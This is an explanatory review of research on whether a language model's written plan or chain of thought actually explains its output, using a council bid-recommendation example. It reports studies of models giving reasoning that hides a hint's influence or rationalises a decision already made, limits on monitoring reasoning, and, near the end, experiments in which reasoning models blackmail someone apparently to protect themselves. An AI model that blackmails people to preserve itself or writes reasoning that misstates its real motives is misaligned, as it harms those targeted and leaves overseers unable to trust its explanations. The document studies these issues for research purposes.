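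Zaman and Srivastava applied Pearl's formulas to their hints, using only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They measured the indirect effect with the hint absent. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore passed on some of the hint's influence without disclosing it, so it helped produce the answer but was incomplete. When metadata gave away the answer, most of the effect was generally direct. A subtler hint, which marked the answers with black squares, worked more through the reasoning.

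These experiments involved short reasoning followed by a single-letter answer. A long report gives the model many more chances to go back to the prompt, so the direct share could well be larger for outlines.

### Meaning, wording and mere presence

Even when an output depends on its plan, it may not depend on what the plan means. Suppose the plan says "recommend Bid A" and Bid A is the cheaper of two bids. Changing the instruction to "recommend the cheaper bid" keeps the meaning, so the recommendation should stay the same. Changing it to "recommend the rival of Bid A" reverses the meaning while keeping the letter A, so the report should switch to Bid B. If it still recommends Bid A, the model may be responding to the letter rather than to the instruction. Replacing the whole plan with irrelevant text of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from the extra tokens alone.

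Extra tokens can matter even when they are meaningless, because the model does some computation at every position. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Some later models do gain. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes tests on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Placeholder Latin worked equally well. On a set of arithmetic problems, however, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%. A researcher who deletes an outline and finds that the report gets worse should therefore check whether filler in the outline's place would have prevented the decline.

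Particular words and numbers can also matter more than the argument around them. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), a model had to extract answers from finished chains of reasoning about competition maths. Shuffling the lines made little difference. Hiding only the final answer where it appeared in the chain cut accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%, and hiding every digit cut it to zero. Digits are much of the content of a maths problem, so this isn't dependence on mere wording. Still, a report could depend on the "A" in the fourth line and stay the same if the three lines before it were reordered.

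*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) makes a more radical argument by comparing a model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The words have to be useful to that person, but an observer could easily misread them. The paper also describes a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by building each number from the ones before. The program could just as well add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it uses one, so that it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would need those numbers to get its result, but a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about every one.

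An outline could in principle work like this, with "compare track records" serving some purpose other than the obvious one. Levy and colleagues acknowledged a reason to doubt this, which is that models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary language and may therefore use words in the ordinary way. Ordinary usage seems likely for most outlines, especially because the model has usually learned to write reports that match them. But this is a hypothesis about the model that reading the outline can't confirm.

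### Is the reasoning mainly latent?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* extends the doubts about written reasoning by comparing three explanations of why models do better when they reason before answering. The improvement may come from the meaning of the written text, from the extra computation whatever its form, or from reasoning that happens mainly in hidden states, which the text expresses only in part. The paper defends the third explanation as the best default assumption.

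Even in the paper's own experiments, support for its argument depended on the task. On school maths problems, corrupting the written reasoning while preserving the relevant hidden states did 4.9 points less damage than the reverse. On questions that needed facts from several documents, where the set-up required a written search plan for success, corrupting the text did 1.9 points more damage than corrupting the hidden states. Extra computation mattered most on harder maths that involved a lot of search, and no explanation was clearly best supported on programming tasks.

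A written plan can affect a report only through hidden states, since the model processes every token through them, so hidden states and text are not competing explanations. Evidence that the reasoning is latent counts against the outline as a cause only if those states get the choice from the prompt rather than from the outline. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It used activation patching to measure how much more damage came from replacing hidden states at the reasoning tokens than from replacing matched control states. In some models and tasks the difference was close to zero, even though the reasoning looked plausible.

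The best argument on the other side comes from the structure of the transformer. Within one step, information can move only to higher layers and later positions. The model can feed a result back into the lowest layer only by writing a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, it is at most 11,662. If a task needs a longer chain, the model has to write out some of the intermediate steps. Since this is an upper bound, the practical limit could be far lower.

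In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found much lower limits on a simple puzzle. The model saw a map with several equally long paths leading out from a centre, and had to name the first stop on the path to a given destination. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 did better than chance on paths of up to seven steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which the researchers trained on the puzzle, learned to solve paths of up to five steps. Models trained to write out their reasoning handled 20 steps easily. However, Xu and colleagues noted that small transformers in earlier work had handled at least 15 steps without written reasoning, after training on a mix of short and long paths. The limit therefore seems to depend mostly on what models discover on their own, and training could raise it.

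This probably gives the council's outline little protection, because choosing between two bids may not need a long chain of steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress long serial reasoning into a few hidden steps, but it identifies classification and extraction as tasks where a model loses nothing without its written reasoning. Comparing two prices is closer to those than to a 20-step puzzle. Models are also getting better at answering without writing anything first. Gould, Ward and colleagues tested this with over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes. That task length has been doubling roughly every year, although the uncertainty is wide.

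The argument is also weaker for outlines than for reasoning traces. When a model reasons at length and then gives a one-word answer, any long calculation has to go through the reasoning because there is no other text. A report, however, contains hundreds or thousands of tokens of its own. If weighing the bids does require many written steps, the model can take them after finishing the outline, in the paragraphs that compare prices and track records.

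## Why a text that matches its plan may not be explained by it

When a report follows its outline closely, it is natural to conclude that the outline explains the report. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The model wrote the outline before the report.
2. The report matches the outline.
3. The match is too close to be a coincidence.
4. Therefore, the outline explains the report.

Narayan and colleagues relied on this inference when they claimed that a blueprint explains its summary. The premises are often true, although the first can fail in systems that alternate between planning and writing. Zierstek and colleagues' book-writing model plans the later chapters only after finishing the first, so if a later chapter's plan matches chapter 1, chapter 1 may have shaped the plan.

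Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because something other than coincidence or the outline could have produced the match. For example, weather forecasts come before the rain and match it too often for coincidence, but they don't cause the rain.

### A common cause in the prompt

The clerk's wording can lead the model to choose Bid A in both the outline and the report, so the two may match because of the prompt alone.

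A study of summaries gives an idea of how much a common cause can make a text match its plan. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, to summarise short stories and television episodes. They wanted to know whether planning reduces hallucinations, which are statements that the source doesn't support. They tried question-answer plans like Narayan and colleagues' blueprints, numbered lists of the main events, and event lists with questions attached.

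For each kind of plan, they trained one version of the model to write the plan and then the summary, and another to write plans and summaries as separate tasks. The second version therefore wrote each summary without seeing a plan.

Automatic metrics showed no clear benefit from planning. Two of the researchers also checked summaries of five short stories by hand. They counted how many of the plan's points appeared in each summary, and how many of the summary's claims the story supported. (They called the second measure "faithfulness", but it concerns the story, not the plan.)

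| Plan | Plan points found in summary | Claims supported by story |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% |
| Questions, written first | 70% | 68% |
| Questions, written separately | 14% | 78% |
| Events, written first | 92% | 74% |
| Events, written separately | 72% | 74% |
| Events and questions, written first | 98% | 71% |
| Events and questions, written separately | 65% | 77% |
| Events, supplied by Claude | 88% | 85% |

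When the model wrote event plans and summaries separately, 72% of the plans' points still appeared in the summaries. The model didn't have the plans when it wrote these summaries, so the match must come from the story and from what the model learned in training. Writing the plan first raised the figure to 92%, so the plan itself may account for about 20 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two versions were trained differently and the sample was tiny.

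The summaries that followed their plans most closely were no more accurate than those written without a plan. The plans contained hallucinations at about the same rate as the summaries. Grenander and colleagues concluded that errors in the plans led to errors in the summaries. That is plausible, but the model made about as many errors without a plan, so it is also possible that it misread the story and repeated the mistake in both texts.

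To see whether better plans would help, they replaced the model's event plans with plans by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger model that had written the training plans. They checked 20 of Claude's plans and found that more than 98% of the points were correct. With Claude's plans, the share of supported claims rose from 74% to 85%, which suggests that the content of the plan made some difference. The share of main events covered by the summaries also rose, from 43% to 74%. Some of that gain probably came from length, because the model's own plans were sometimes so long that they left little room for the summary.

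### What the plan leaves open

Even with Claude's plans, the story didn't support 15% of the claims in the summaries. Grenander and colleagues noticed that the model tended to follow the plan and then start making things up. The event plans deliberately left out most details, so a summary could include every planned event and still get the details wrong. In one story, a spaceship captain gives an alien leader a musical medallion. A summary by Phi-3.5-mini placed the gift much later than the story does. A plan point such as "Humans make first contact with the planet's inhabitants" would match both the story and the summary.

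An outline can explain a feature of the text only if it is specific enough to distinguish that feature from the alternatives. For example, the outline item "make a recommendation" can't explain why the text recommends Bid A rather than another bid.

### What the model would have written anyway

A plan can also describe what the model would do without it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which AI agents tried to fix software bugs. The agents' standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Although developers wrote this plan rather than the models, the same question arises of whether it explains the agents' behaviour.

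When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, most runs by the coding model Devstral-small still went through the four phases in order, with some extra actions in between. Its close adherence to the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan caused this behavior. When they gave it a plan that put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from finding the code to patching it, as the new plan required, but it had mostly done the same without a plan.

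A plan may not explain a matching text even when the model uses the plan. Suppose the model copies "Bid A" from its outline into the report, but would have compared the bids and chosen Bid A without the outline. The outline helped produce this report, but a councillor who wants to know why the model preferred Bid A to Bid B will learn more from whatever would have led it to Bid A anyway.

### Fitting a plan and being guided by it

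In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine drew a distinction that makes these objections more precise. He imagined two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first system, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* the speech of all the boys because both describe it correctly, but each system *guides* only the boys who learned from it, because guiding is causal.

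Plan adherence is a kind of fit, while production, which requires the output to depend on the plan's text, is a kind of guidance. Quine added that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Being able to state a plan doesn't guarantee that the plan has any effect, but an outline may seem like such a good explanation because the model has just stated it.

More than one plan can fit the same report. The council's report fits both "compare the bids and recommend the better one" and "make the case for Bid A, starting with the price". If the clerk swapped the two prices, the first plan could lead to Bid B, but the second would still lead to Bid A. A reader can't tell from the original report which plan guided the model, because the plans differ only in what would have happened with another prompt.

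Quine made a similar point against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers unconsciously follow one grammar rather than another that allows the same sentences. Quine replied that such a claim needs evidence from how speakers are disposed to behave, beyond which sentences they accept. (The usual view is that Chomsky answered this criticism, but King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues that he did not.)

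Even if a model's text matched its plan on every possible prompt, this would not show that the model followed the plan to produce the text. In *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) called two programs *weakly equivalent* if they always give the same output for the same input, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure. For example, one program could sort bids by repeatedly picking the cheapest one left, and another by inserting each bid at the right place in a growing list. Both would give the same result, but a description of one program would be wrong about how the other works. Similarly, a report can contain the planned comparison of prices and track records even though the model chose the bid in some other way.

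Behaviour can fit a plan that never existed. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes Pengi, a program that plays a video game where a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Sometimes the penguin has to walk to a cube, kick it into line with a bee, walk around it and kick it again. A planning program would write down these four steps and make the last kick because it had reached step four. Pengi has no plan and makes the same kick because it detects that the cube is now in line with the bee.

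### What varied plans can show

A good argument that outlines do explain reports is that models can follow many different plans, including plans that other people wrote. If the clerk supplies the outline, it can't be a record of the model's own earlier choice, so when the report follows it, the outline seems to be having an effect.

A text's match with an outside plan is evidence that the plan shaped the text if the plans vary while the rest of the prompt stays the same. Using an outside plan is not enough. The summaries contained 88% of the points in Claude's plans, but those plans described the same stories that the model was summarising, so much of the match could have come from the stories themselves.

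Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether the supplied outline recommends Bid A or Bid B. If the model ignores the outline and recommends Bid A with probability *p*, the chance that the report matches the outline is

0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the outline recommends Bid A or Bid B. If the outline had no influence, the report would match it half the time, whatever the model's preference, and ten matches in ten runs would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the model writes its own outlines, and the prompt leads it to choose Bid A 95% of the time in the outline and, independently, 95% of the time in the report. The two would match in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of runs without any influence from the outline. Ten matches in a row would then have a probability of about 37%, so they would be weak evidence that the outline influenced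 the report.

In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained models to analyse a maths problem before planning and writing the solution. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 46.8% when they replaced the analysis with one that didn't match the problem, but hardly fell when they replaced it with a generic one. So a wrong analysis could mislead the model, even though the right one had added little to its success on these problems. The training also rewarded plans that followed the analysis, so a model without such training might be harder to mislead.

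If the report follows randomly varied outlines, the researcher can conclude that the outline helps produce the recommendation, at least when someone supplies the outline. This doesn't explain why the model writes "recommend Bid A" in its own outline, or show whether the reason it gives there is true. The result also may not apply to the model's own outlines, because a model may treat a user's outline as an instruction and its own as a draft.

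### Plans as resources

A plan can also influence a text without determining it. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) argued that people use plans as resources for deciding what to do, not as programs that control their actions. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also look at the terrain.

Agre and Chapman gave the example of three people who found a subway station in an unfamiliar part of Boston from one sentence of directions. The sentence didn't mention a fence they had to go around, or that one of the streets had no sign where they needed to cross it. They found the station by combining the directions with what they could see and what they already knew about streets.

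These observations are about people, but a model writing a report can also draw on both the outline and the bids. It may take the order of the sections from the outline and the figures from the bids, while both affect the recommendation. The outline would then explain part of the report but not all of it. The outline's influence may also differ from one item to the next.

Schmidt (1999), in *Of maps and scripts*, argued that Suchman's followers had generalised too far, because formal plans and procedures sometimes work more like scripts than maps. He described eleven programmers at a Danish instrument maker who lost track of a shared project and recovered by introducing bug report forms with fixed procedures. A model might likewise use the outline's headings as a script but treat the outline's recommendation more like a suggestion.

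People can also make their work match a plan after the fact. Schmidt discussed a case from Suchman's research in which two clerks investigated an overdue bill whose original purchase order had gone missing. Once they worked out what had happened, they could pay the bill as though the records were complete and fill in the missing documents afterwards. Knowing the standard procedure helped them, but they did not follow its steps in order. A model could similarly settle on Bid A for another reason and then write the planned comparisons to support it.

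### When the text departs from its plan

An outline can also shape a report that departs from it. Suppose the outline recommends Bid A, but while comparing track records, as planned, the model finds the contract that Bid A's firm abandoned last year. It then recommends Bid B and explains in the report that the abandoned contract is the reason for the change. The outline shaped the report up to that point and led to the comparison that changed the recommendation. The councillor should therefore consider the outline and the stated revision together when judging whether the plan is faithful.

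Some scoring rules for agents take changes of plan into account. The instructions in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* distinguish changes of plan that come with explicit reasoning from those that don't. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, once an agent has explicitly replanned, the judge compares its actions with the revised plan. The reason a model gives for a revision may be false, just like a reason in the original plan.

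A plan can also strongly influence an agent that gets a low adherence score. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* includes a strict test that an agent passes only if it carries out every checkable step in the declared order. On simulated household tasks, three models passed in only 22% to 27% of runs, with plans that averaged six to eight steps. Independent errors could account for part of this, since an agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each step of a six-step plan would complete the whole plan only 26% of the time. They can't account for all of it, because one of the models, Gemma-4-26B, passed in 50% of runs with four or five steps and only 5% with six or seven, a much steeper fall than independent errors would produce.

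The bug-fixing agents provide more direct evidence. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the other three models, yet removing the plan substantially reduced its success rate. The success rates of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which tended to work in a similar way without the plan, fell much less. Liu and colleagues concluded that a plan can improve an agent's reasoning even if the agent doesn't follow it properly. But DeepSeek-R1 was also very sensitive to changes in its instructions, which may explain the drop instead. When the researchers removed only the reproduction phase from the plan, the model wrote malformed commands in 349 cases. Under either explanation, the plan's text affected DeepSeek-R1 more than one would expect from the model's adherence score.

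Unexplained departures are more serious, but only for the parts of the text they affect. If the outline recommends Bid A and the report recommends Bid B without comment, the outline doesn't explain the recommendation, but it may still explain the order of the sections. Similarly, the book-writing model's later chapters left out much of their planned content. The plans can't explain what replaced it, but they may have shaped the rest.

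### Four combinations

Adherence and faithfulness are both matters of degree, but clear cases show that a text can have either one without the other.

Suppose the bids are close, the outline recommends Bid A because it is cheaper, and the report does the same. Swapping the prices would have changed the outline, and changing the outline would have changed the report. If the report makes no other consequential choices, it adheres to its plan and the plan is faithful.

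Now suppose the clerk's remark about the council's good experience with Bid A's firm has already settled the recommendation. The outline gives the lower price as the reason, and the report repeats it. The report matches the outline as well as before, but the plan is unfaithful because changing it would not change the recommendation, and the price was not the real reason.

The report that switches to Bid B, citing the abandoned contract, departs from its outline. If that contract really was the reason, the outline and the stated revision together are faithful. The report is also better than one that kept to Bid A and left the contract out, though a scorer who compared each report only with the original outline would prefer the worse one.

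When Phi-3.5-mini wrote question-answer plans separately from its summaries, the summaries showed neither plan adherence nor plan faithfulness. Few of the plans' points appeared in the summaries, and the plans couldn't have influenced them. Yet these summaries had the highest share of supported claims of any version that didn't use Claude's plans.

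## Locating a choice in the prompt, the plan or the writing

When an outline and a report both recommend Bid A, the texts don't show when the recommendation became certain. A researcher can find out by restarting the model from different points. If every run from the prompt recommends Bid A, the prompt has fixed the choice. If runs from the prompt recommend different bids, but runs from the same outline all recommend the same one, the outline has fixed it. If runs from the same outline still recommend different bids, the model is making the choice while it writes the report.

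### Splitting the uncertainty

Real cases are usually mixtures, so it helps to have a number. *Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. A recommendation that is equally likely to be Bid A or Bid B has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0.

As before, X is the prompt and P the plan, here an outline. Y is now the recommendation. The researcher fixes the prompt, samples many outlines, and samples many reports from each outline. The entropy then splits into two parts:

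H(Y | X) = I(Y; P | X) + H(Y | P, X)

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the recommendation given only the prompt. H(Y | P, X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the outline is also known. Their difference, I(Y; P | X), is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the outline reduces uncertainty about the recommendation.

Suppose half of the outlines name one bid and half name the other, and reports follow their outlines 90% of the time. The reports' recommendations are then also evenly split, so the choice has an entropy of 1 bit. Given the outline, the split is 90 to 10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The plan therefore accounts for 0.53 bits and the writing for the other 0.47. The plan's share is only about half because even a one-in-ten chance of departing from the outline leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reports followed their outlines 99% of the time, the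 plan would account for 0.92 bits. At 75%, it would account for only 0.19.

Other features of the same report can have a different history. Suppose half of the reports open with an anecdote, no outline mentions one, and the anecdote is equally common whichever outline the model is following. The writing settles that entire bit. If every report has the same formal tone, the tone's entropy is zero before the model writes anything, so the prompt has fixed it. (Strictly, the prompt and the model's training have fixed it together. The model might write formally whatever the clerk asked for, and only a different prompt would reveal that.)

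Because the prompt stays the same, the hidden states at its end do too, and the mutual information can be interpreted causally. If reports from one outline favour Bid A more than reports from another, by more than chance, something in the outlines' wording caused the difference, though not necessarily the line that names the bid. As with Pearl's effects, P has to include everything the model wrote before the report.

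The estimate requires many reports per outline. With one report per outline, every outline appears to determine its report perfectly. With two, an outline that has no influence on an evenly split choice still appears to account for half a bit of it, because the two reports agree half the time by chance. With ten, this error falls to about 0.08 bits.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes an experiment close to this design. A model sketched solutions to programming problems in ordinary language, then wrote programs from the sketches. When the researchers grouped the programs by sketch, the success rates moved towards 0% and 100%, so much of the variation in success came from the sketch rather than the coding. The result suggests that a model's own plan can affect its output in important ways, although small samples would exaggerate the pattern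 and a program's success is a simpler outcome than a recommendation.

A researcher who also varies the prompt can add a third term:

H(Y) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; P | X) + H(Y | P, X)

In the earlier invented case, the clerk sometimes hints at a preference for Bid A. If half of the prompts contain the hint, the recommendation has 0.99 bits of entropy. The prompt accounts for 0.44 of these, the plan for 0.10 and the writing for 0.46. The plan's share is small, even though a good part of the hint's effect went through the plan, because the formula attributes everything that follows from the hint to the prompt, including changes to the outline. The plan's share includes only what was still undecided given the prompt.

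### A fixed choice may still take work

The formula shows where chance enters, which may not be where the model works out its choice. Suppose Bid A charges a flat fee and Bid B charges monthly rates with several discounts, so comparing them takes a long calculation. If the model always writes out the calculation and always finds that Bid A is cheaper, its recommendation has zero entropy given the prompt, even though the model might have to guess without the written steps. Resampling detects whether differences between plans change the recommendation, but not whether the model needs a plan to reach it.

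In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues found a real example of this difference in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten competition maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. At every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. They then compared the final answers of the two sets, counting from the second set only the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original. As a second measure, they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately.

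The two measures ranked the sentences differently. When the model had to answer immediately, calculations made the most difference. When it could continue, sentences that stated a plan or went back on an earlier step mattered more than calculations. Calculations probably mattered less in this case because the model will usually do them anyway once it has stated its plan, though the answer may still depend on them.

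One problem asked how many binary digits there are in the base-16 number 66666. The model began its reasoning trace by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, and the chance of a correct final answer fell from sentence to sentence. The chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, although the arithmetic that led to the correct answer, 19, came much later. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 did not reveal this rise.

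A sentence like this resembles a line in an outline because it describes what the model will do next. But the model wrote it partway through a problem, after its first attempt, whereas an outline usually comes before any of the work. The study also covered only 20 traces and one main model.

### Sharp turns and gradual drift

Sometimes swapping one likely token for another leads to a very different result. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for these *forking tokens* in answers by GPT-3.5. At each position in an answer, they took every token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the outcomes.

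In one example, the model had to identify an actress born on a certain date as a step towards answering a longer question. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia Sara", and almost every continuation from there ended with that wrong answer. Other points where the likely outcome changed were harder to anticipate, such as an opening bracket before a remark that the solution didn't need.

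The frequency of abrupt shifts depended on the task. They appeared in 63% of answers when the model had to join the last letters of several names, in 43% on a broad set of exam questions, and in none when it had to track a coin. The task most like report writing was a short story that had to finish with one of two given endings, and only about two of the 30 stories (7%) had an abrupt shift. A second measure suggests that the opening of a story still doesn't settle its ending. On average, the model had only a 27% chance of getting through a story without sampling a token that led to a clearly different distribution of endings, because each such token was unlikely but there were many opportunities to sample one.

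Some apparent turns are only sampling noise. With 30 continuations, an estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 times per token and found that most of the movement disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp breaks. They also found that checking every 16 tokens instead of every four more than doubled the error near a fork. If we sampled the council's report only at the end of each section, we could learn that the recommendation became certain somewhere in the price comparison, but not in which sentence. These tests used multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, so the results may differ for long reports.

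Reasoning models also tend to settle on an answer abruptly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues cut off reasoning traces after each sentence and made the model answer. In maths traces from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across four sets of problems, Gemma-4-26B reached its final answer after an average of 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

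The reasoning after the jump mattered much less than the reasoning before it, but corrupted checks there can evidently still change the model's answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers in the part after the jump, gpt-oss-20b gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 27% when they altered numbers in the part before it. They called the later part "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer, which is a little too strong. The study can't show how often a prompt determines the answer, because the researchers excluded traces where the model answered correctly without reasoning.

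A choice can also form gradually, with no turning point. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. The hinted model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so the hint made it reconsider less.

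If the clerk's remark about Bid A's firm works the same way, it would be a mistake to look for a single sentence that decided the choice. The remark could affect which facts the outline includes, how it describes them and whether the model checks them. The entropy formula still works because it treats the outline as a whole.

### Plans that matter and reasons that don't

Resampling can also test whether the reason a model gives affects its decision. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which reasoning models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. A model often repeats an idea after it has been removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, and removing them had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed someone. Sentences that laid out a plan,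 such as sending an email that threatens to expose an affair, had more influence.

The planning sentences partly met the production requirement used for outlines, but the motive they stated may not have been an accurate report. The motive could still have been real if it came from the prompt and the sentences only expressed it, in which case removing them would not change its influence.

The same paper includes a decision closer to the council's. A small model, Qwen3-8B, read a CV for an IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. The versions of the CV differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a gender and ethnicity. Macar and colleagues selected eight prompts on which the answer varied, with "yes" in 46% of runs on average, and sampled 500 traces for each version. They resampled once from every sentence and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Remarks that a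 previous job was more senior pushed the model strongly towards "no", and the names changed how often the model made certain remarks. A trace can therefore contain the sentence that swayed the decision without showing why the model was more likely to write it for one candidate than for another.

### Answers that probes can read before the reasoning

The most direct evidence for pre-commitment comes from hidden states at the end of the prompt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from some premises, an action is socially acceptable, or a statement about sports is plausible.

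Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the final colon and built a probe from the difference between the average state before a "yes" and the average state before a "no". They trained it on 500 questions per task and tested it on 500 others. They evaluated it by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

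They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasoning, in one test with an ellipsis and in the other with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answer changed after removal | Answer changed after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgements | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
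| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, which was also the task where written reasoning helped most. For example, written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90%, but left its accuracy on anachronisms almost unchanged. This fits the idea that models already have the easier answers before they start writing, and work out the harder ones as they write.

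When removing the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the removal test shows that the model didn't need its written reasoning, but not that it already had the answer at the colon. Cox and colleagues treated the test as direct evidence that the answer forms before the reasoning, but the logical deduction results make that doubtful. Removal rarely changed those answers either, even though the probes were weak and most of the models were more accurate with reasoning. The model still processes several more tokens after the ellipsis before it answers, and it can still attend to worked examples in the prompt, so it might compute the answer at that point.

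Misleading reasoning had a larger effect on nearly every model and task. On the anachronism task, all five models switched answers more than half the time, even though the probes could predict their original answers almost perfectly. Later text can therefore change a model's answer even when its pre-commitment is highly predictable.

The contrast between easy and hard questions also appears in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could often predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before a second model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy began near chance and improved as the models reasoned. A close comparison of two complicated bids might resemble the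 science questions, while a choice between a cheap bid and an expensive one is probably more like recall.

### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden states while the models reasoned. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to it, because any large disturbance can make a model answer at random, which would change about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random vectors did. The gap was largest in the two biggest models, mainly because random vectors affected them less.

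The reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible. It called the sentence implausible without steering, but with steering it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases the reasoning remained correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same claim.

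Some altered answers drew a valid conclusion from false premises, and others drew an invalid conclusion from true premises. Both patterns suggest that steering did more than confuse the models, but most altered answers fit neither. In a random sample of 200, an automatic judge found 47 of the first kind and 40 of the second. Another 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and the judge mistook the remaining five for sound reasoning. Answers with both faults became more common with stronger steering, so some of the altered answers probably do reflect general damage.

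The results were also much weaker in the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were harder to predict before the reasoning, except on anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with the random vectors, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggested that training had made this model's answers depend more on its written reasoning. The method may also have been unsuited to that model.

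### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to choose whether to call a software tool or reply without one. The researchers used the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks, which include requests that the available tools can't fulfil.

Probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Their predictions got noticeably worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

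The dip might mean that the models reconsidered, or it might be an artefact of probing one position at a time. Boppana and colleagues found that probes on a single token's hidden state performed near chance during long reasoning, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded. Soon after the reasoning starts, the current token's hidden state may mostly represent the sentence in progress, while the model can still retrieve the decision from earlier positions through attention.

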